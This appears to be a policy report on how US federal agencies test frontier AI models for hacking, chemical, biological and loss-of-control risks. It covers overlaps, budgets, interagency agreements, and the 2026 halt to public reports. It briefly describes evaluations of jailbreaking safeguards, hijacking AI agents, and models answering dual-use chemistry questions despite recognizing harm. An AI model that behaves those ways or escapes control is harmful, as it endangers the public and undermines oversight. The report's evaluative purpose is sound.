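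Auditors found repeated effort in purchasing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, the agencies had no lasting system for recording what they learned, which made it harder to improve their testing. GAO made four recommendations on collecting and applying those lessons. Two departments may therefore each work out from scratch how to test a similar chatbot. They could avoid this by sharing records, without merging anything.

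Three other audits point to a shortage of staff or organization:

- In June 2026 GAO reported on the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons. After large staff cuts in 2025, the remaining employees had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.
- The Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST lacks sustainable processes for running the National Vulnerability Database. Smith (2026), in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*, lists gaps in planning, processing and coordination.
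- The Energy Department's inspector general warned in December 2025 that the department has no department-wide framework for governing AI and needs clearer lines of authority, as MeriTalk reported.

The three suggest that an agency with a mandate to test may still lack the people to do it, though none deals with tests of commercial AI models.

### Who tests hacking ability

Three groups of federal testers are publicly known to measure what AI can do in a cyberattack.

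| Tester | What it measures |
|---|---|
| CAISSI | Whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, solve hacking puzzles and break into a simulated company network; whether its safeguards block malicious requests; whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent |
| NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Hacking ability against a classified threshold; the tasks are secret |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for the Energy Department | Whether attacks can make AI for the power grid fail (Mjölnir); how well AI agents attack and defend simulated power systems (Stormbreaker) |

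The methods of CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, are the easiest to examine. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code it likes. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2%. CAISI also gave the models 285 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, which require finding a hidden piece of text.

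Later in July the center and Britain's AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to break into.

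The two institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after its release and four days before its developer was due to let people download it. A small center can evidently work fast, even without an agreement with the developer. But the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few cyber evaluations, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

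If the NSA runs ExploitBench on the same models and sends the scores to the same officials, it duplicates the center's work. It could easily do so, because the benchmark is public. A second run might still be useful. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in the center's own report. If both scores were about equally precise, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, so the two setups may have differed in a way that affected the scores.

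### Who tests chemical and biological risk

The center's published biology test covers less than its name suggests. It measures whether a model answers a private set of sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. This makes it a reasonable test of safeguards but a poor test of a model's knowledge, because a model that confidently gives a wrong recipe could look more dangerous than one that gives a short, correct hint.

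The center's newest chemistry test, DualChem, does score accuracy. Scale AI, which builds tests and other tools for evaluating AI, published it on October 28, 2026. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement with the center announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

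DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone planning an attack, because the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the data private.

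Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a score is about 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between them. The models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

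Scale wanted to study uplift, meaning the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. An accuracy score is only indirect evidence of uplift. Suppose a procedure requires ten correct answers, and the model gets each one right 67% of the time, independently of the others. A novice who trusted the model completely would get all ten right less than 2% of the time. A novice who could check the answers elsewhere, or try again after a failure, would do better. Only a trial with people, like the one at Los Alamos, can measure uplift directly. The center has drafted a guide to measuring uplift, which NIST has opened for public comment until February 22, 2027.

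Other agencies work on these risks without publicly testing models. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security sent the president a study of the risks from AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) described. NIST has a separate task, which is to develop standards and tests for screening suppliers and equipment that make DNA to order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The screening framework places duties on the suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers.

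The largest public gap in biology concerns biological design tools, AI programs that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Chatbot safeguards do not control these tools, and both universities and companies build them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges the center to test the most advanced ones with help from the TRAINS Taskforce. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them.

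Agencies would not learn much about new models by adding similar written questions or running old benchmarks more often. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that could matter for real attacks.

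### Testing for purchases and research

The GSA runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try AI tools such as chatbots and code generators before adopting them. The Commerce center supports the platform's evaluations under a memorandum of understanding announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. The center selects and interprets the benchmarks and does hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. This division of labor is sensible because it combines the GSA's knowledge of what agencies buy with the center's expertise in testing it.

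NIST splits its own AI work between the center and its Information Technology Laboratory, as it told its advisers in March (NIST, 2026). NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the National Science Foundation as a major funder of research in the field. That research could produce better testing methods, but funding it does not make the foundation another tester of companies' models.

### Overlaps and gaps

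The next table gives each pair the strongest of GAO's terms that public information supports. Another auditor could move some pairs by one step.

| Pair | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | | |
| CAISSI and the NSA | Overlap, possibly duplication | Both measure hacking ability and inform officials, but the NSA's tasks are secret |
| CAISSI and Livermore | Overlap | Both test AI agents' ability to attack, but Livermore simulates power systems and serves utilities |
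| NSA and Livermore | Fragmentation, possibly overlap | Nobody outside can tell whether the NSA also tests attacks on power systems |
| **Chemistry and biology** | | |
| CAISSI and Los Alamos | Overlap | Both ask whether a model could help a novice, one with written questions and the other in a laboratory |
| CAISSI and Homeland Security | Fragmentation | Both work on the risk, but only the center has published tests of models |
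| Los Alamos and Homeland Security | Fragmentation | The laboratory ran a trial, while the department studied the threat |
| **Purchases and research** | | |
| CAISSI and the GSA | None | They divide the work by agreement |
| GSA and the Pentagon | Fragmentation | Both buy and test AI, and GAO found that lessons are not carried over from one purchase to the next |
| National Science Foundation and any tester | None | The foundation pays for research |

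No two agencies clearly duplicate each other's testing. Reuters reported that the White House complained about coordination with Commerce, but that complaint was about how close the center's leaders were to White House decisions, not about duplicate testing.

The gaps are easier to name:

- **Defended networks:** the simulated company in the published tests has nobody trying to stop the attack.
- **Biological knowledge:** the center's published biology test does not score accuracy.
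- **Hands-on help:** the Los Alamos trial had ten participants, too few to settle much.
- **Biological design tools:** no agency has a clear duty to test them.
- **Secret chemical and biological tests:** no single agency leads them.
- **Loss of control:** no agency is clearly responsible for testing it.

Secret tests may already fill some of these gaps, most likely the first. Merging the known testers would fill none of them unless the merged agency also received more people or a broader assignment.

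### Money and staff

The $10 million a year usually quoted for the Commerce center is its appropriation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors a larger center, puts the center's actual funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the center received from a federal technology fund for 2025 and 2026.

The same difference explains two conflicting comparisons with Britain. ABC News put the British institute's budget at about eight times the center's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

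Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center. No current head count for the center is readily available. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that cost, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with almost nothing left for computing or outside experts.

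The comparison with Britain has limits. The American center's budget leaves out the specialists it borrows from other agencies, and the NSA and the laboratories do their own tests. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. That figure is not very useful, because testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

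Estimates based on the work itself are much lower:

| Proposal | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited center | $26 million |
| Institute for Progress, center that can do all its tasks | $84 million |
| Representative Obernolte | About $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

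The last estimate, from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, includes dedicated high-security computers. The higher figures all come from people who want to expand the center. The Institute for Progress consulted evaluation organizations and used British staffing as a benchmark, so its estimate is not independent of the British comparison. The president's request is stronger evidence, because his administration wants little regulation of AI but still asked for more than twice the current appropriation, and did so before Mythos appeared. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress in January that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

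Roll Call reported that in June Obernolte offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, calling the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient", but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so the $20 million is poor evidence of how much money members think the work needs.

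No comparable total is readily available for AI testing at the Energy and Defense departments, because Energy spreads its work across laboratories and programs and the NSA's budget is classified. The Genesis Mission's billions can't be compared with the center's $10 million because they are mostly for using AI in science.

The center's budget limits how much a merger could save on the civilian side. If all of the center's work were redundant, closing it would free about $15 million, less than a fifth of the $84 million estimate. Savings at the NSA could be larger, but outsiders can't tell. Sharing tests might save more than sharing results. The Institute for Progress expects a fully funded center to spend $24.6 million a year developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million running evaluations and monitoring the field. If agencies all used the same tests, they would save some of the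 $24.6 million, but they would also have the same blind spots.

Developers' behavior also points toward a shortage, though less clearly. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. A company burdened by repeated federal tests would be unlikely to do that unless it hoped a stronger center would replace the other federal testers. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American testers may have found less, or the companies may not have published the American findings.

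### What an audit would have to examine

This inventory comes from public announcements, so it favors agencies that publicize their work. It would leave out a classified team even if that team tested every major model. The number of testers is also a poor measure of how much testing takes place.

Congress could settle most of the dispute by asking GAO to examine every federal test of, say, the ten most capable models released in one year. For each test, auditors with clearances would record:

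1. the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
2. the risk, the tasks and the number of attempts;
3. the staff hours and computing used;
4. who received the result, and whether anyone acted on it;
5. whether the agency knew of similar tests elsewhere, and repeated one on purpose.

Two tests of the same version, with the same tasks and the same recipients, would count as duplication unless one was a deliberate check on the other. Auditors could then pair each of the ten models with each risk on a list of major risks and look for pairs that nobody had tested. They should also ask developers how many hours they spent on federal requests, which no agency's budget records. If repeated tests used up a large share of those hours, the case for a single lead would be much stronger. If most pairs were untested, Congress would do better to pay for more testing first.

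GAO would need more cooperation than it got for its 2025 review. Officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet its auditors then, though the science office sent written comments. The inspectors general of the departments involved could help with the classified part, and Congress could publish the totals without naming the tasks. Agencies might still be slow to act on the findings. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on federal AI requirements, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four.

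## Whether coordination agreements change what agencies do

If an audit found repeated tests or gaps, the agencies would have to divide the work differently, usually through a written agreement. Past agreements have produced many meetings and reports, but have less often settled which agency pays or which one yields in a dispute. A 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA included a rule for disputes, but critics complained that it favored the wrong agency.

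### GAO's eight practices

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends eight practices to agencies that work together:

1. define common outcomes;
2. ensure accountability, for example by tracking progress;
3. bridge organizational cultures, which includes building trust and agreeing on terms;
4. identify leaders and plan for their replacement;
5. clarify roles, including how to make decisions;
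6. include all the relevant participants;
7. pool staff, money and information;
8. put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

GAO started from a list of practices it had published in 2012. Its staff reviewed research from 2017 to 2022 and interviewed nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials who had led joint work. They asked the officials to validate and update the list, then asked everyone they had interviewed to comment on the new version. The biggest change was to split one practice into two. Analysts took examples from 58 of GAO's own reports.

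The list is therefore a good summary of what experienced people believe, but it is weak evidence that the practices cause success, because GAO did not compare agencies that followed them with similar agencies that did not. Analysts also looked for reports that discussed collaboration or applied the earlier list, so the examples were unlikely to contradict it.

Some of the examples are still useful. A 2014 law required three departments to carry out a job training program together. Political appointees from each department guided the work, career officials set the timelines, and nine working groups helped write the regulations and develop a common way to measure performance. When the Department of Agriculture was taking over an animal disease laboratory from Homeland Security, it made the transfer part of the performance standards for the managers responsible, and GAO found the work on track.

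A legal duty to coordinate is not always enough. In 2016 Congress required a coordinated strategy on global food security, but six years later the agencies still had no ready way to see each other's planned spending. The lead agency told GAO it did not plan to build a database for this but would explore a new working group. At the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office, the 16 sites had no common definition of research and development, so the office could not be sure they were reporting the same thing. Agencies that test AI would have the same difficulty if they counted "evaluations" differently.

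An audit can sometimes correct a failure to coordinate. In 2019 the State Department told Congress it planned a new cybersecurity bureau. Officials at six agencies that worked with the department on cybersecurity told GAO they had not known about the plan. After GAO objected, the department consulted other agencies before opening a successor bureau in April 2022.

### The record in quantum research

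Quantum computing research is a close comparison. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation share most of the civilian work, and the NSA contributes. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2018) found that a new interagency group had a charter but had not fully agreed on roles or common outcomes. It recommended that the group's four co-chairs fully adopt GAO's collaboration practices.

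That December, Congress made coordination a legal duty through the National Quantum Initiative Act, which required the group to write one five-year plan by December 2019 and another by December 2024. In January 2023 the White House science office, one of the co-chairs, explained to GAO how the group was following each practice, including the one on roles. GAO then closed the recommendations as implemented.

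Three years later, GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that the group's planning documents listed the agencies without describing their roles and had no measures of progress on quantum computing. As of August 2025, the agencies had not completed their own plans or the overall plan meant to combine them. Officials said meetings kept everyone coordinated, but they could not supply records of the outcomes.

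The findings do not quite contradict each other. In 2026 GAO used a different checklist, written for national strategies, and looked only at quantum computing, which receives about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion a year the government spends on quantum research. The agencies may also understand their roles without having written them down. But the group satisfied GAO on collaboration, largely on the basis of its own account, without finishing the combined plan, so a good score on the eight practices is a poor guide to results.

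The agencies did carry out other parts of the act. The White House opened a coordination office in March 2019, and the group published five annual budget reports. In 2020, the Energy Department set up five research centers for which Congress had authorized money. A later law required the National Science Foundation to commission a study of the quantum workforce by February 2023. The foundation has not done so, partly because its funds did not cover all the studies Congress had required. It did pay two universities for a smaller study.

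The budget reports mostly required each agency to describe its own work, whereas a combined plan required the agencies to agree on priorities. This may explain why the reports appeared and the plan did not.

Coordination went somewhat better in synthetic biology, which redesigns living things. The National Science Foundation's interagency group listed priorities for investment at a workshop in 2019. After a presidential order in September 2022, the White House and the agencies published goals and roles for biotechnology as a whole. GAO accepted this as implementing the recommendation it had made more than five years earlier. These results are also documents, and they do not show whether the research improved.

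### NIST, the NSA and the 1989 agreement

The agreement between NIST and the NSA had more practical effect. EPIC, a privacy group critical of the NSA, writes in *Computer Security Act of 1987* that in 1984 President Ronald Reagan gave the NSA control over government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. Congress reversed this with the Computer Security Act, which became law in January 1988 and made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for security standards for most unclassified federal systems.

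In the act, Congress told NIST to coordinate closely with the NSA and other agencies, partly "to avoid unnecessary and costly duplication of effort". In March 1989, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding on how to do this, which set up a working group with three members from each agency. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, reprints both the act and the memorandum.

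| Question | 1987 Act | 1989 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Does NIST have to follow the NSA's technical guidelines? | Only as far as NIST finds them suitable | The same |
| When does NIST ask for the NSA's help? | Where appropriate | On all matters related to encryption methods |
| Who can stop a standard? | The president personally, with notice to Congress | Either agency can hold up work on a security technique by disagreeing |
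| At what stage? | After NIST has developed the standard | Before the public hears of the technique |
| What happens in a dispute? | The president decides | After 60 days, either agency can appeal to the two departments' secretaries, and the matter can go to the president; work waits until someone decides |

GAO, Congress's auditor, objected to the memorandum within weeks. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) testified for GAO that the NSA seemed to keep "an influence the act was designed to diminish", but conceded that NIST might still exercise strong control in practice, whatever the memorandum's wording.

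The agencies replied in December 1989 that the appeal process covered only a narrow class of problems, mainly in encryption, where publishing a technique could harm national security. NSA officials later added that the act's own procedure came too late, because a technique is already public once NIST proposes it as a standard. This concern is reasonable and also applies to tests of AI's hacking ability.

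Critics also disliked a clause that made NIST accept the NSA's security ratings of products without further tests. The agencies had a better answer to this criticism, because companies had worried about having to pass two sets of tests, and a senator had assured them during the debate on the bill that one would be enough. The clause reduced NIST's authority but also prevented duplicate testing.

Digital signatures, which show who sent an electronic document and whether anyone has changed it, are an example of how the arrangement worked. When the working group's talks began, its NIST members preferred RSA, a method that could also encrypt messages. The group settled on a method developed with NSA funding that could only sign them. RSA was also patented, which gave NIST another reason to avoid it. After outside criticism, the agencies doubled the maximum size of one of the main numbers in the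 chosen method from 512 to 1,024 bits, which made it harder to break. The Commerce Department issued the standard in May 1994, about five years after the talks began.

It is hard to say how much of this the memorandum caused. In 1982, seven years before the memorandum, NIST's predecessor began looking for a similar method but stopped at the NSA's request. The memorandum may mostly have formalized influence that the NSA already had.

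NIST was also short of experts and money of its own. Its computer security program had 17 staff in 1988 and about twice as many in the following years. From 1990, other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, provided 30–40% of the program's funding. An agency in that position would find it hard to overrule the NSA under any agreement.

### Joint product tests and a suspect standard

NIST and the NSA also tested security products together. By 1994 they were dividing evaluations between them, and their engineers compared experiences to keep the results consistent, according to a summary the NSA gave the Office of Technology Assessment. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* record that the two agencies decided to write common criteria with Canada and several European countries. NIST and the NSA each had a representative on the editorial board.

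In 1997 the two agencies founded the National Information Assurance Partnership to run tests under those criteria. Private laboratories test products such as firewalls, the government checks the laboratories' work, and other countries accept many of the certificates. The NSA now manages the partnership, and a NIST program accredits the laboratories.

This is probably the best precedent for joint AI tests. It had a specific product, a published method and a clear division of labor, and it has lasted almost 30 years. Its effect on security is less certain. GAO reported in 2006 that users valued the independent tests but that nobody had measured how well the program worked.

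Cooperation between NIST and the NSA failed badly over a standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys that nobody can guess. The standard, which NIST published in 2006, included four methods. One, Dual EC, relied on two constants that came from the NSA. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output, though outsiders could not tell whether anyone had.

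In September 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted a weakness in Dual EC, a method in a NIST standard. NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard. It advised people to stop using Dual EC, reopened the standard for public comment and later removed the method. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers recommended that it develop enough expertise to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published revised procedures that put more emphasis on openness.

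Working with the NSA did not always lead to a bad standard. When NIST chose a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2001, it held an open competition. Cryptographers around the world tried to break 15 designs, and NIST chose one by two Belgians. The NSA advised NIST and later approved the winner for classified information. The public competition seems to have protected the standard better than any clause in an agreement would have.

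### How far the comparison with AI holds

The parallel with NIST is closest in staffing. The Commerce Department's center is a small civilian body that needs the NSA's knowledge of hacking, as NIST needed its knowledge of cryptography. If nobody at the center can judge the NSA's advice, the center will have to accept it.

The NSA's incentives in AI testing differ from those in encryption, though. A secret weakness in an encryption standard could let the agency read messages protected by that standard anywhere in the world, but a weak AI test would give it no such access. The NSA might instead withhold a test task that would reveal its own methods.

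The law also differs. The 1987 Act put a civilian agency in charge, so critics could accuse the NSA of taking back authority that Congress had removed. No statute reserves the AI hacking tests for CAISI, so if the NSA dominates them under Executive Order 14409, it will be doing what the president asked.

The 1989 rule for disputes would also work badly for AI. Suppose CAISI wants to publish a hacking test and the NSA objects. If work has to wait until the dispute is resolved, the NSA can block publication by leaving it unresolved, and a 60-day dispute would outlast the 30 days of early access to a model. A better rule would let CAISI go ahead after, say, two weeks unless the Secretary of Defense objected in writing and told Congress. The security agencies could still stop a dangerous publication, but a senior official would have to take responsibility for the decision.

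### The Energy–Commerce agreement of 2024

The main agreement on AI testing between two civilian departments is the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department. Energy's under secretary for science signed it on July 22, 2024, and NIST's director signed a month later. The departments intend to work together to evaluate AI models, research them and reduce their risks. The agreement covers testbeds and technology that protects private data.

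The departments divided the tests as follows:

- Energy leads tests for nuclear and radiological risks, both classified and unclassified. It also performs classified and unclassified tests for chemical and biological risks.
- Commerce leads unclassified tests for other risks to national security and the public, including chemical, biological and hacking risks.
- Commerce also leads unclassified tests of models that act on their own or escape human control.
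- Commerce leads the negotiations with AI companies for access to models, on behalf of both departments.

This agreement is more specific than many others of its kind. Its clause on access addresses repeated requests to developers, which the TEST AI Act does not. It also assigns responsibility for testing for loss of control, one of the gaps in the current arrangement. The division is less clear for chemistry and biology, where Commerce leads the unclassified tests but Energy also performs them. The agreement has no procedure for resolving disagreements over those tests.

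The agreement's other terms are weak. It creates no legally binding obligations and moves no money or staff, and each department pays its own costs. The Energy Department promises its "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests for computer time. The agreement runs for five years, until August 2029, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

The two departments announced the agreement on October 30, 2024, 69 days after the last dated signature. They had intended to announce it within 30 days of signing, but may have been waiting for President Biden's national security memorandum, which came out six days before the announcement. Both press releases gave priority to classified tests for chemical and biological risks, but they differed on who was helping whom. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) described Energy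 as lending its capacity and expertise to the AI Safety Institute and NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding* described the institute and NIST as lending theirs to Energy.

### Whether the agreement survived, and what it produced

The agreement probably survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. It mentions the order only in its background section. The departments cited other legal authority, namely the law that set up the Energy Department and several of NIST's statutes, and Trump's revocation did not change any of these. Neither department has announced that it is leaving the agreement. In May 2025 the sponsors of the TEST AI Act still called the collaboration "ongoing".

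The agreement still exists on paper, but the departments may not be using it. It named two coordinators, the head of the Energy Department's office for emerging technologies and, for Commerce, the director of the AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, and the institute has since changed its name twice and lost another director. The coordinators were supposed to meet at least once a year, but no public record shows whether they have.

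No published test or testbed seems to credit the agreement. The Energy Department's nuclear work with Anthropic began before the agreement, and Los Alamos paid for its own biology study with OpenAI. The agreement may have helped bring the National Laboratories into the TRAINS Taskforce three months after the agreement's last dated signature, but NIST tied the taskforce to Biden's national security memorandum.

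The lack of public results is only modest evidence that the agreement failed, because the work it gave priority to is classified. The departments said they intended to maintain a website on the agreement and their joint work. They could have made the agreement's effects easier to judge by publishing even a list of unclassified projects.

### The agreement against GAO's practices

GAO has not assessed the 2024 agreement. The marks below are based on applying GAO's questions to the agreement's text, and another reader could set some of them one step higher or lower.

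| Practice | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common outcomes | Partly met | Lists kinds of work, but no results to achieve by a given date |
| Accountability | Not met | No measures of progress and no reports to Congress |
| Organizational cultures | Partly met | Provides for visits and for briefing cleared Commerce staff on secret results, but does not define terms such as "evaluation" |
| Leadership | Partly met | Names two coordinators, without a plan for replacing them beyond written notice |
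| Roles | Mostly met | Divides the risks and gives one department the talks with companies, but has no way to settle disputes |
| Participants | Partly met | Includes the weapons laboratories, but not the NSA or Homeland Security |
| Resources and information | Partly met | Promises to share information and try to provide computers, without money |
| Written agreement | Mostly met | In writing and open to extension, but with no scheduled review |

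The agreement is strongest on practices that the two departments can satisfy by writing something down and weakest on accountability, which would have required them to let someone else check their progress.

The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA was stricter than the 2024 agreement in some respects. It required annual work plans, quarterly project updates and a progress report within 14 days of an issue reaching the working group. It also had a procedure for disputes, which the 2024 agreement lacks. Most of these terms would count in the memorandum's favor under GAO's practices, although GAO objected to the memorandum. One test in those practices is whether the partners have agreed on a way to make decisions, and a procedure can meet that test while favoring one partner.

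### What goes with results

The most important feature of an agreement seems to be a specific task to complete. The job training departments had to issue regulations, and the product testing partnership had to certify firewalls. An agreement between CAISI and a laboratory would probably work better if it called for joint biology tests of three named models by June, for example, than if it called for cooperation on biological risk.

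Funding matters almost as much. Congress authorized money for the quantum research centers, and they opened. The National Science Foundation delayed the workforce study partly because it lacked funds. The Energy Department's duties under the 2024 agreement all depend on available funds and staff, so it can meet them without lending any scientists.

The partners also need a rule for settling disputes that does not reward delay, and the weaker agency needs its own experts. The 1989 memorandum shows the danger of omitting such a rule. NIST's later experience with random numbers suggests that having its own experts may matter more, because a fair procedure does little for an agency that cannot tell whether the advice it receives is sound.

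These conclusions rest on a handful of cases. A detailed agreement may be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, because agencies that already want to work together will find it easier to agree on a product and a budget. GAO's cases are also a poor sample, since GAO often audits programs that already worry Congress.

### Evidence that would settle it

Auditors could learn a good deal about the 2024 agreement by asking Commerce and Energy for a log of requests. The log would list each time Commerce asked for a laboratory's computers or staff, what it received and how long that took. It would also list each model that Commerce obtained for Energy and each result that one department sent the other.

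The timing of changes in cooperation would help to separate their possible causes. If cooperation rose after August 2024 and continued after Trump revoked Biden's order, the agreement or the staff's own habits may have sustained it. If it collapsed in early 2025 while the agreement stayed in force, the president's support probably mattered more. Requests for help with chemistry and biology would be better evidence than nuclear tests, which Energy would have to run anyway.

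There may be too few requests to support a conclusion. If the laboratories granted four of eight requests in the year before the agreement and nine of twelve in the year after, the share would rise from 50% to 75%, but chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in four. Auditors would therefore also need to interview the people who made the requests and those who refused them, and ask whether anyone mentioned the agreement.

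A randomized trial would be more convincing. Congress could fund joint tests at a randomly chosen half of the laboratories that volunteer and leave the rest under the existing agreement. After two years, auditors could compare how many tests each group had finished and whether developers or officials had acted on the results. With perhaps ten laboratories, the trial could detect only a large difference. But supporters of funded mandates expect a large difference, so finding none would be a good reason to doubt their view.

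## Whether secrecy and White House control weaken the tests

When agreements between agencies leave a dispute open, the White House can settle it by telling both sides what to do. It can also tell a tester to keep quiet, and officials reportedly did so in June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Outsiders cannot see how this affected the tests, but they can fairly easily trace its effects on public reporting.

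### The halt to public reports

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's center, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The story cited several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal linked the decision to fears that people would misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

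Under Trump, the center had mostly published reports on Chinese models. These reports included NIST (2025) on several DeepSeek models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. More followed after the reported halt, starting with NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Published | Model | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | The most secure one answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack on its safeguards, against 8% for American models; the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
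| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading models |
| *June 2026* | *Reported halt* | |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking ability only, tested with the British institute |

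The halt was therefore partial. The center has also posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and it still publishes testing methods, such as the draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ABC News overstated the halt in November when it said the center had stopped publishing its research.

The public lacks reports on American models. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful, so it was keeping most results private before anyone told it to. In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that the two most capable models finished their simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but they named neither model, so a bank cannot use the report to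 learn which American model is better at hacking.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, pointed out another omission in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) complained that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had called for that research. A small staff in a hurry might explain the omission, but fear of helping hackers cannot, since knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda doesn't help anyone break into a network.

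Members of both parties have asked about the secrecy:

- On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible". The letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) also praised the NSA's expertise and urged the two agencies to work together.
- On August 3 five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, including which agencies assess models and which decide what happens to them. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter.
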